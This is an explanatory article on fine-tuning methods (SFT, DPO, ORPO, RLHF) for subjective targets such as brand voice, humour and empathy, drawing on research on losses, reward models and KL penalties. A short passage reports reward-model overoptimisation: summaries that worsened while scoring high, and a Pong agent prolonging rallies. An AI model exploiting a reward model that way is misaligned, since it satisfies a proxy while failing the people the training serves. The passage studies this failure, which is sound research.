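# DPO and ORPO compared with supervised fine-tuning for subjective target behaviour

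## Subjective targets and the data used to train for them

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text, usually on a fairly small set of examples, to change how it responds. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, keep to a format or write in a particular manner. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce one target answer per prompt. They can instead give it two answers per prompt and mark the one that somebody preferred. The established way to train on such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a second network to score answers and then reinforcement learning to raise the scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) train on the pairs directly, without the scoring network or the reinforcement learning.

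The word "subjective" covers several different things here, and they may not all need the same training data. A common and plausible piece of advice, repeated by large vendors, is to use SFT for tasks with a correct answer and preference pairs for tone, empathy, humour or values, where there is none.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

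*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, explains that fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A prompt changes only the model's input. A firm that wants cheerful replies can put "be cheerful" at the start of every conversation, or train the model until its replies are cheerful without the instruction.

Whole responses have probabilities too. Write x for the prompt and y for a response made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The model, seen as a probability distribution over responses, is called the policy and written π. The probability of the response is then a product with one factor per token:

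π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In the textbook example, the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. SFT, DPO and ORPO all work by raising or lowering probabilities like these.

The products shrink very fast. An answer of 2,000 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰². This is far below the smallest positive number that a standard floating-point variable can hold, so the computer would round it to zero. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, give this as the reason for working with logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the same answer has a log-probability of 2,000 × ln 0.5, or about −1,386, which is easy to store. Log-probabilities are never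 above zero, and more likely answers have log-probabilities closer to zero.

A good answer can have a low log-probability. Long answers score lower because they contain more tokens. The probabilities of all possible replies also sum to 1, so if a prompt has thousands of equally good replies, each gets very little.

### Demonstrations and preference pairs

A demonstration is a prompt paired with one target response. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt asks for a translation of "No tenía lavandería" and the target is "It didn't have a laundry facility." Someone has to write the target, or at least choose it as worth copying.

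A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the simplest procedure, a model generates both responses and a person or another language model picks the better one. One example in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, adapted from a public dataset, asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected answer is just "Yes." The chosen answer falsely states that all processed foods sold in bottles in the US are called smoothies. "Chosen" means only that the answer was judged better than the other. Jurafsky and Martin note that many chosen answers in such datasets are poor, but that training on them still seems to help as long as the rejected answers are worse. A developer who used the ketchup answer as a demonstration would train the model to repeat a falsehood.

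Discarding the rejected response turns any preference pair into a demonstration, but making a pair from a demonstration requires a second response and a judgement of which is better.

### What makes a target subjective

Arithmetic is the usual contrast to subjective targets. In a word problem about how many cups of seed a man needs to feed the birds from December to February, at one cup a day, the answer is 90, and a program can compare the model's last number with it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls such tasks verifiable because they have a definitive ground truth, and calls tasks with subjective criteria, such as aesthetics or creativity, non-verifiable. Unit tests and mathematical solvers are fast and cheap, whereas human annotators and large LLM judges (language models that score responses in place of people) are slow and expensive, a bottleneck that *Intrinsic Selection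 and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes.

A subjective target is a behaviour whose quality people can judge but no automatic check or single right answer can determine. Behaviours fit this definition for different reasons.

Many different answers can meet the agreed standard for a brand's voice. For example, a company could accept ten thousand different replies to a question about a late parcel, and staff who know its style guide would still mostly agree on whether a given reply fails.

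Humour and empathy are supposedly qualities that people recognise but can't fully specify. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's preferences goes unspecified. They gathered 317 million real-world judgements (upvotes, prizes, acceptances) on 2.8 million texts. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they built one model that was given only the results of programmed checks and written criteria, and another that was also trained on the texts themselves. The preference that only the second model could predict is the part nobody had managed to put into words. Checks and written criteria accounted for only 57% of the predictable preference for stories rated by a crowd. They accounted for about 85% for jokes on Reddit, which surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be one of the hardest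 fields to articulate.

That 85% is only a share of what a model could predict about upvotes, and the predictions were weak. The best single criterion for jokes scored about 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. A list of criteria that sorts good jokes from bad ones also doesn't enable anyone to write a good one. Still, the result makes humour a less clear example of a quality that can't be specified than people tend to assume, and short fiction a better one.

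The same data also show that subject matter doesn't determine whether a target is subjective. A program can check a calculation, but readers have to judge whether the explanation is good. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, programmed correctness checks barely predicted which answer was accepted (0.55 at best), while written criteria such as brevity and a clear argument reached about 0.65.

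Judges differ on taste and values. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I hate boomers", which everyone understands, though people disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. The paper separates this from ambiguity, which more context would resolve, as when a reader can't tell whether a slur comes from a member of the group it names. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) makes a similar distinction for people who design labelling schemes. Tighter definitions resolve disagreement that comes from vague criteria, but where disagreement reflects legitimate differences of view, the scheme should allow several labels. A useful test is whether sharper instructions would bring the judges to honest agreement. They would for a brand's voice, but for values they would mostly hide the disagreement, and a preference pair would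 record the view of whoever happened to label it.

Real behaviours don't always fit a single category. Empathy belongs partly with values because annotators can disagree about it, even though it looks like something people recognise on sight. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) cites earlier work on mental-health text that found such disagreement.

Researchers also tend to use "subjective" more narrowly than vendors do. Khurana and colleagues reserve it for tasks with several plausible labels and no single valid one. The interview questions in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) define a subjective annotation as one that depends on personal values, feelings, tastes or opinions. A brand's voice hardly fits either definition, because once the company has set its standard, whether a reply meets it doesn't depend on the annotator's taste.

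### A borderline case: the summary

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. Their paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, calls summarisation a "subjective task", although part of the task, accuracy, is objective. To find out how their models had improved, they had labellers rate accuracy and coherence separately. Checking accuracy takes careful reading, but a statement in the summary either appears in the post or doesn't. How easily the summary reads is subjective. The overall verdict is also subjective, because somebody must decide how much extra coverage is worth how many extra words, a trade-off the paper describes as arbitrary.

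In that study, labellers who had received detailed instruction and regular feedback matched the researchers' choice in 77% of comparisons, and researchers matched one another in 73%, where chance would give 50%. They therefore shared a standard, though a loose one. Agreement has been lower on other schemes. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instructs raters to score informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness independently, but *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) reports near-zero agreement on a comparable four-part scheme, of which it then kept only coherence and consistency. Asking raters to score qualities separately doesn't ensure that they can tell those qualities apart.

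The definition covers this case if it applies to qualities rather than whole tasks, so that a summary's readability is a subjective target but its accuracy isn't. Ordinary preference pairs complicate training because each has only one label covering every quality. If a labeller rejects a summary because it contained a fabricated claim, the pair gets the same kind of label as one in which the labeller just found the other summary smoother.

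### OpenAI's version of the claim

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (June 2025), a guide for developers who paid to fine-tune its models, lists "tasks with subjective quality" among the things SFT is not good for, and subjective preferences, such as tone and politeness, among the things DPO is good for. OpenAI reasons that DPO does well where quality can't be measured objectively, typically because several outputs are valid.

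The same table lists "customizing response structure or tone" as a strength of SFT, so tone is a reason to choose SFT in one row and DPO in another. The two entries are compatible if SFT gets a model into roughly the right register and DPO refines it. OpenAI recommends a workflow in that order, with SFT on some of the preferred responses followed by DPO on the pairs. But this is a claim about the order and division of labour between the two methods, which is much weaker than the claim that SFT is unsuited to subjective work.

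A later table, in OpenAI's *Model optimization*, lists tone only under DPO and describes SFT as suited to prompts with "ground truth" responses. The same table includes nuanced translation among the uses of SFT, although a text can have many acceptable translations. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes DPO as a way to tune for "subjective decision-making" but asks developers for a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt.

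OpenAI is now closing the service and will let existing customers start new fine-tuning jobs only until 6 January 2027. Microsoft's *Direct preference optimization* gives similar advice, recommending DPO where there is "no clear-cut correct answer" and tone or style matters, and Microsoft (2026) still lists style, tone and brand voice among its best uses. Microsoft adds that customers who struggle to assemble enough data for SFT often already have preference data in user logs and A/B tests. That may well be true, but it concerns how easy the data is to get, not what a model learns from it.

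### Good Vibes Corp

The guide demonstrates DPO with an invented company, Good Vibes Corp, that wants its support assistant to sound upbeat and personal. The data are synthetic. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, expanded ten customer questions into a set of 500, then answered each question twice, once under an instruction to be outrageously friendly and once under an instruction to be terse, with no empathy or politeness. The friendly answer became the chosen response and the terse one became the rejected response. Each pair was stored with a neutral instruction ("You are a customer-support assistant") in place of the original two, so that the model being trained would have to learn to be friendly without being told to.

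Of the 500 pairs, 400 (80%) went into training, 50 into validation and 50 into testing. A larger model, GPT-4.1, was the LLM judge and scored replies to the test questions from 0 to 4. A reply that is polite but lacks obvious enthusiasm gets 2, and a warm one with at least one emoji, exclamation mark or upbeat phrase gets 3. GPT-4.1 mini's mean score was 2.525 before training and rose by 0.45 after DPO, to just under 3. In the one comparison printed, about faster delivery, the original reply explains that upgrades depend on the store's policies, and the tuned reply opens with "Hi! I'd be happy to help with that."

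The change is in the intended direction, and the example works as an illustration of the method. It provides no evidence that DPO suits subjective targets better than SFT, because none of its models were trained with SFT. The case is also easy. The target is a brand's voice, with a standard so explicit that a program counting emojis and exclamation marks could do part of the judge's work, and the blunt replies are so curt that any customer-service department could easily choose between the replies in each pair. GPT-4.1 mini itself wrote the friendly replies under a one-sentence instruction, so it could already produce the style before training. An SFT run for comparison could have used the same 400 prompts and friendly replies, with no new data.

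## Supervised fine-tuning: learning from one target answer

SFT on those 400 friendly replies would minimise a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and a target response y, the loss is the negative log-probability of the target:

L_SFT(x, y) = −log π(y|x) = −[log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

At each position, the training software gives the model the prompt and the earlier tokens of the target, even where the model would have written something else. It then calculates the loss from the probability that the model assigns to the target's next token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Unlikely tokens therefore cause large updates, and *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) points out that these can be disruptive. If a company trains a formal model on chatty replies, much of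 the early change probably comes from the few words and emojis that the model would rarely have written.

### What one update does

For each possible next token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's current probability, minus 1 if that token is the target. Training moves each score against its gradient, so the target's score goes up and every other token's score goes down in proportion to its probability.

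In the earlier example, "so long and thanks for", the next token is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33, and we treat the remaining 0.23 as a single third token. If the demonstration continues with "the", a step of size 1 applied directly to the scores raises the score of "the" by 0.67 and lowers the scores of "all" by 0.44 and the third token by 0.23. After softmax, the probabilities are 0.58 for "the", 0.26 for "all" and 0.16 for the third token. "All" is also a good continuation, but its probability fell the most because it was the most likely alternative, and the formula has no term for whether an alternative is good or bad.

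Training changes the scores indirectly, by updating the model's weights. All prompts and responses share those weights, so an update on one reply also shifts the probabilities of many others. A model can therefore learn a generally cheerful tone from a few hundred examples.

### Copying the frequencies in the data

Write q(y|x) for the share of the demonstrations for prompt x that have y as their response. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the model's distribution differs from that of the data:

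D_KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y|x) log [q(y|x) / π(y|x)], summed over all responses y

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The average SFT loss for the prompt is H(q) + D_KL(q‖π), where H(q) is the entropy of the data, a measure of how varied the demonstrations are. Training can't change H(q), so minimising the loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) states this result as a proposition. The loss is lowest when the model gives each response a probability equal to its share of the data. If one in ten of a company's demonstrations is curt, the best-fitting model is curt about one time in ten.

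Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel, four replies are equally good, and the model gives each a probability of 0.25. If the data contain only one of the four, the loss is −ln 0.25 = ln 4, or about 1.386. With only one reply in the data, H(q) is zero, so the whole loss is divergence, which training can remove. The loss reaches zero only when the model gives the demonstrated reply a probability of 1 and the other three a probability of 0.

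If the data contain all four replies equally often, the average loss is again 1.386, but now all of it is entropy and the divergence is zero. Each demonstration still pushes the probability of its own reply up and the other three down, but these pushes cancel on average because the model already gives each reply its optimal probability of 0.25.

Training with the same loss function removes the variety in one case and keeps it in the other, so the weakness comes from having one answer per prompt, not from SFT itself. When the data contains all four replies, the loss penalises the model for making any of them too unlikely. If the model's probability for one reply dropped from 0.25 to 0.01, the divergence would be at least 0.6, and it would grow without limit as the probability approached zero.

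In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) provide some evidence that real models behave like this. They proved that when training has converged, the average entropy of a model's next-token predictions equals its training loss. A model that can't fit its data exactly should therefore end up more varied than the data. In OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data, they found that the two quantities matched closely on the data each model was last trained on. Entropy still fell during SFT, which they attribute to the low entropy of the fine-tuning data. However, their result concerns single tokens averaged over the training data, while users care about whole replies to new prompts.

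Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured whole replies. They fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a public set of instructions paired with demonstrations, and scored the overlap in wording between different outputs for the same prompt from 0 to 100. For a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters, overlap rose from 11 to 23 on short stories and from 13 to 45 on a set of short instructions. Overlap increased in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test. An LLM judge also rated the outputs higher after SFT, with the Mistral model's stories rising from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5.

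The narrowing depends on how hard the loss pushes the model towards the one target answer, as well as on the data. Klypa and Cherednichenko designed a different loss that keeps the model from becoming too confident and gives more weight to tokens it predicts poorly. When they trained the Mistral model with this loss on the same demonstrations, its overlap was 13 for stories and 21 for short instructions, and quality fell slightly.

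### Several answers per prompt

The obvious remedy is to collect more than one reference response for each prompt and average the ordinary SFT loss over them. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Escaping the Mode Lottery* on seven models with an instruction-following dataset, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 randomly selected responses per prompt. The loss on unseen reference responses fell with every increase in the number of responses, by a total of 0.07 to 0.16 depending on the model.

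The benefit varied a lot between datasets. Going from one response to two cut the loss by 10.1% for competitive programming, 2.6% for instruction following and 1.8% for dialogue. Programming gained the most, even though a program can check the answers, because one problem can have many different correct solutions. How much answers vary matters here, and that is different from how subjective they are. The comparison is imperfect because the programming data offered 64 candidate responses per prompt and the dialogue data only 7. The loss also measures fit to the reference responses, so it is weak evidence of whether anyone would like the model's replies.

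More responses per prompt usually mean fewer prompts for the same money. Amin and colleagues derived the number of responses that makes best use of a fixed budget:

K* = √[(V_within / V_between) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a response)]

V_within is how much the loss varies between responses to the same prompt, and V_between is how much the average loss varies from prompt to prompt. If a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, the formula gives 3.3 responses per prompt for the programming data and 1.1 for the dialogue data. One answer per prompt was therefore close to the best use of the budget for dialogue, contrary to what the late-parcel example might suggest.

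Part of the reason may be that similar prompts can supply the missing variety. A company's records may contain two hundred questions about late parcels, each with a different reply, and the model learns from all of them. To test this, Amin and colleagues built a dataset with four paraphrases of each prompt and four valid responses. Training on a single prompt and response gave a loss of 1.691. Using four responses to one prompt lowered the loss to 1.622, and using four paraphrases, each with its own response, lowered it to 1.616.

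They also tried four paraphrases with nearly identical responses, which gave 1.630. They call this substantially weaker, but it still achieved about four fifths of the improvement. Most of the gain in this test seems to have come from using four training pairs instead of one, and only a little from differences between the answers.

### Soft labels

When the output is one of a few fixed categories, the developer can include the full spread of annotators' opinions in the target. Suppose seven of ten annotators label "I hate boomers" as hate speech. A hard label records only the majority view, whereas a soft label records 0.7 and 0.3, as Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026) describe in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*. The cross-entropy loss against the soft label is lowest when the classifier predicts those same probabilities. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025)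 argues for this kind of training on the grounds that disagreement is often legitimate, and cites evidence that annotators' demographics affect how they judge politeness.

Single labels can convey the same information as soft labels if they change during training. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) drew a new label for each example from the annotators' votes at the start of every pass through the data. They proved that this has the same expected loss as training on the soft labels. In an experiment on 10,000 small photographs with many human votes each, the two methods had nearly equal losses against the full distribution of votes (0.505 and 0.510), while training on the majority label gave a loss of 0.728.

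When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn label fixed for 50 passes before drawing another, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. This is close to a direct test of the late-parcel argument, because the loss function and the source of the labels stayed the same and only the variety over time changed. However, the experiment used image classification, where the model chooses among ten categories.

Free-form replies have no such short list, so nobody can collect votes on every possible answer to a customer. The practical substitute is a handful of reference responses, which are a small sample from the distribution that a soft label would record in full.

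### Training without bad answers

SFT demonstrations, however varied, are all answers to imitate. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three possible responses, to which a model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. An annotator has marked the first as better than the second, and nobody has judged the third. SFT on the first response has zero loss only when the other two have probabilities of zero, so it treats the response known to be worse the same way as the unjudged one, which might be the best of the three.

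Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), who introduced ORPO, tested how supervised fine-tuning affects the probability of rejected responses. They trained OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preference pairs from conversations with an AI assistant. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones, even though the rejected responses played no part in the loss. Some rejected responses ended up more probable than the chosen ones. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the absence of any penalty for unwanted answers, which ORPO adds.

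The pilot study shows that training on good answers doesn't automatically suppress bad ones, but it doesn't show that the model came to favour bad answers. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, in the same language and usually on the same topic, so a model with little training on dialogue will give both more probability as it learns what an assistant's reply looks like. The model's behaviour depends on the gap between the two probabilities, which can widen even as both rise.

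The missing penalty is not a full explanation, because normalisation pushes every non-target token down. The model also uses the same weights for all responses, so training on the target can raise similar ones. Yi Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), tracked this in more detail, using SFT on the chosen responses from HH-RLHF and another preference dataset in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The probability of the chosen responses rose throughout. Rewordings of them rose at first and later fell, while ungrammatical strings fell from the start. Ren attributes the pattern to two opposing effects. Training raises responses that are similar to the target, while normalisation lowers every response other than the target. As the model becomes confident in the target, the first effect weakens and the second outweighs it.

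On this account, whether SFT makes a rejected response more or less likely depends on how closely it resembles the chosen one and how long training lasts. That could also explain why Yin and colleagues got a different result with programming tasks, where SFT raised the model's confidence in the chosen programs and lowered it in the others. Their models had already specialised in code, so they had less to learn about the general form of a program. No one seems to have tested this explanation directly.

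### Training on the best of several samples

A developer can use judgements of quality in SFT without changing the loss. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer trains on that response as if it were a demonstration. The judge can be a person, an LLM or a reward model (a network trained to score responses). Hong and colleagues mention two earlier projects that repeated this cycle, by Li and colleagues (2023) and by Haggerty and Chandra (2024).

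Fine-tuning on the best of several sampled replies solves part of the problem of bad answers. Suppose that half of a model's replies to complaints are curt and that the judge always prefers a warm one. With eight samples per prompt, all eight would be curt for only one prompt in 256, so the selected data would contain almost no curt replies. SFT teaches the model to match that frequency, so it becomes less curt. The method uses the same kind of judgement as a preference pair, but without a contrastive loss, which compares the chosen response with the rejected one.

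Selection also changes which of the good replies the model learns. In the earlier example, the model writes each of four equally good replies with probability 0.25. If the judge has a very slight but consistent preference for one of them, that reply makes up 68% of the training data when the judge picks the best of four samples. With the best of sixteen, it makes up 99%, and the model almost stops writing the other three.

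Amin and colleagues proved a general version of this result and observed the effect in training. Selecting the highest-scoring responses produced the models with the highest reward scores, but the least diverse outputs and the worst fit to the reference responses. Whether that is a problem depends on the judge. If customers really prefer one reply, the developer will want the model to use it more. But if the judge slightly favours emojis by accident, the model could learn to put one in nearly every reply.

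## Comparisons, reward models and RLHF

Choosing the best of several samples takes a judge who reads every sample, which is expensive if the judge is a person. In RLHF, people compare a limited number of responses and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model can then score as many new responses as the training needs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used this method to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The procedure goes as follows:

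1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on demonstrations (SFT).
2. Sample two or more responses to each of many prompts, mostly from the SFT model.
3. Ask people which response they prefer.
4. Train a reward model to predict those preferences.
5. Use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's responses, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

### Behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate

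Training neural networks on comparisons in this way began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. For example, few people could work the joints of a one-legged simulated robot well enough to demonstrate a backflip, and it's hard to write a formula that rewards a good one. The researchers watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip from each pair. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

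"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons between video clips because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Comparisons also worked much better than scores as training data on the simulated robots, even when a program supplied exact scores. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

Most viewers would agree on whether the robot landed a backflip, so the target isn't strongly subjective. The problem was producing a demonstration. Many subjective targets are easier to demonstrate, and someone who wants a cheerful reply about a late parcel can usually write one. Jokes are closer to the backflip, because many people who laugh at a good joke couldn't have written it.

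### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ converts any gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and larger gaps give probabilities closer to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

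The formula also works in reverse. If 70 of 100 people prefer A to B, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. If 90 of them do, it is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197.

Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores. Scores of 0.847 and 0 predict a 70% preference for A, and so do scores of 100.847 and 100. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, and each prompt can have a different constant. Comparisons within prompts therefore can't establish that a reply to one customer was better than a reply to another. The false ketchup answer could also outscore the bare "Yes" by 0.847, the same gap as between two excellent answers. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

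### Training the reward model

A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a different last layer, which outputs one number for the whole response instead of a score for each possible next token. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The loss for a pair is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the choice the labeller made:

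L_R(x, y⁺, y⁻) = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

With the 70–30 split, a gap of 0.847 gives a loss of 0.357 for each person who chose A and 1.204 for each who chose B, for an average of 0.611. A gap of zero, which predicts an even split, gives an average of 0.693. A gap of 3 overconfidently predicts that 95% of people prefer A, and its average loss is 0.949, higher than for a gap of zero.

This works well when 100 people judge the same pair, but that almost never happens. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both collected a single judgement for most of their comparisons. If the only label on a pair favours A, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, and the label doesn't reflect the 30% who would have disagreed. The reward model can approximate the 70% only by learning from similar pairs in which the labeller chose differently.

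Labellers' time is the main expense, so Ouyang and colleagues asked them to rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response appeared in many pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

Reward models improve only slowly as comparisons are added. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on all the comparisons, approached the accuracy of a single human labeller.

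### What one scale can't represent

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that quality lies on a single scale and that only the gap between two responses on that scale affects which one people choose. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the two gaps add up to 1.695 in log-odds, so about 84% should prefer A to C, which a developer could check.

Real choices can be impossible to represent with a single score per reply. Suppose a customer compares three replies about her late parcel. She prefers A to B because A is warmer, B to C because B gives a delivery date, and C to A because C is half as long. The scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If she makes each of these choices two thirds of the time, the Bradley-Terry model fits them best by giving all three replies the same score and predicting 50% for every pair, so the reward model learns nothing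 from her preferences even though they are quite regular.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles in human preferences to different attributes dominating different comparisons. Pooling different people's preferences can also create cycles. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which three people each have consistent preferences, but averaging them produces a cycle of two-thirds majorities.

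Replacing the labellers with an LLM judge doesn't remove the problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested language models' choices against a weaker condition than Bradley-Terry: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Nearly every combination of model and dataset violated this condition by more than sampling noise could explain. In one set of moral dilemmas, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

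It's less clear how much this limitation matters in practice. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduces a reward model that can represent cycles and that predicted cyclic preferences better than a Bradley-Terry model did. But the test data contained only cycles selected from a larger dataset, so the result doesn't show how common cycles are. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bradley-Terry is still the most common basis for training reward models.

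### Reinforcement learning under a penalty

Once the reward model is ready, the developer freezes it and trains the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself writes. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The setting β (beta) determines how much the policy pays for differing from it. In practice, the software subtracts β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] from the score of each sampled response. A response that the policy writes ten times as often as the reference model does therefore loses 2.3β.

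The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between sampling responses from the current policy and updating the policy, so that responses that scored better than expected become more likely and the others less likely. It removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one round.

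PPO estimates the expected score with another network, called a critic, so a developer may have to run four large networks at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several newer algorithms that don't use a critic, including GRPO.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence determines how heavily a model is penalized for dropping a reply. In SFT the data distribution comes first, so the loss grows without limit as the model's probability of producing a demonstrated reply approaches zero. The penalty for dropping a reply is limited in RLHF, where the policy comes first. If the reference model writes four replies equally often and the policy writes only one of them, the penalty is β ln 4, or 1.386β.

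A small β lets the policy write the preferred reply almost every time. Suppose the reference model writes only replies A and B, equally often, and A's score is 0.847 higher because 70% of people prefer it. With β = 1, the policy that maximises the objective writes A 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, it writes B about once in 4,800 replies. Both figures come from the exact solution of the objective, which is also the starting point of DPO. SFT on 70 demonstrations of A and 30 of B would train the model towards writing A 70% of the time, since it has no β. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for their final models, which would allow an even more extreme result. However, training often stops well before the optimum. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) calculates the best achievable reward in one experiment and reports that the policy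 was still significantly below it after two million samples.

The penalty also protects against errors in the reward model, which is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models with weaker and weaker penalties. Labellers liked the summaries more at first. With further optimisation, the summaries got worse while their predicted scores stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Even the better reward models favoured longer summaries. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model with 6.7 billion parameters did so only 63% of the time.

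Collecting new comparisons during training also helps with this. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

### Continuing a story in a happy or descriptive style

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, and two of their four tasks were about style. For these, they fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on a collection of books and had it continue short excerpts by about a sentence. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, looking for "positive and happy" text for one model and "vividly descriptive" text for the other.

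When the models were trained on 5,000 of these choices, labellers preferred the happy model's continuations to the starting model's 88% of the time. For the descriptive model, the figure was 86%. Training on 20,000 choices made no clear difference. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station. The starting model had the constable ask if he could help, and the happy model had him wave them in with twinkling eyes.

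The researchers and the hired labellers often disagreed about what counted as happy, making the same choice on only 38% of the sentiment questions, where guessing would give 25%. Presumably 5,000 noisy choices were enough because the style was simple and the model could already write it. The labellers also had to judge only style, since Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

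This is probably the early study closest to the vendors' advice about tone, but it has no SFT baseline for style. The researchers compared the happy model with another model also trained with reinforcement learning, using scores from a classifier that separated positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The second model lost 77% of the time, which shows that people's choices were a better source of reward than the review classifier. Nobody tested a model fine-tuned on a few thousand happy continuations, which might have done just as well.

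### Summaries

Ziegler and colleagues did include SFT baselines for their other two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and news articles. The RLHF models trained with 60,000 labels won 97% of comparisons against these baselines on Reddit and 80% on news. They also beat the human-written reference summaries 96% and 84% of the time, which made the researchers suspicious.

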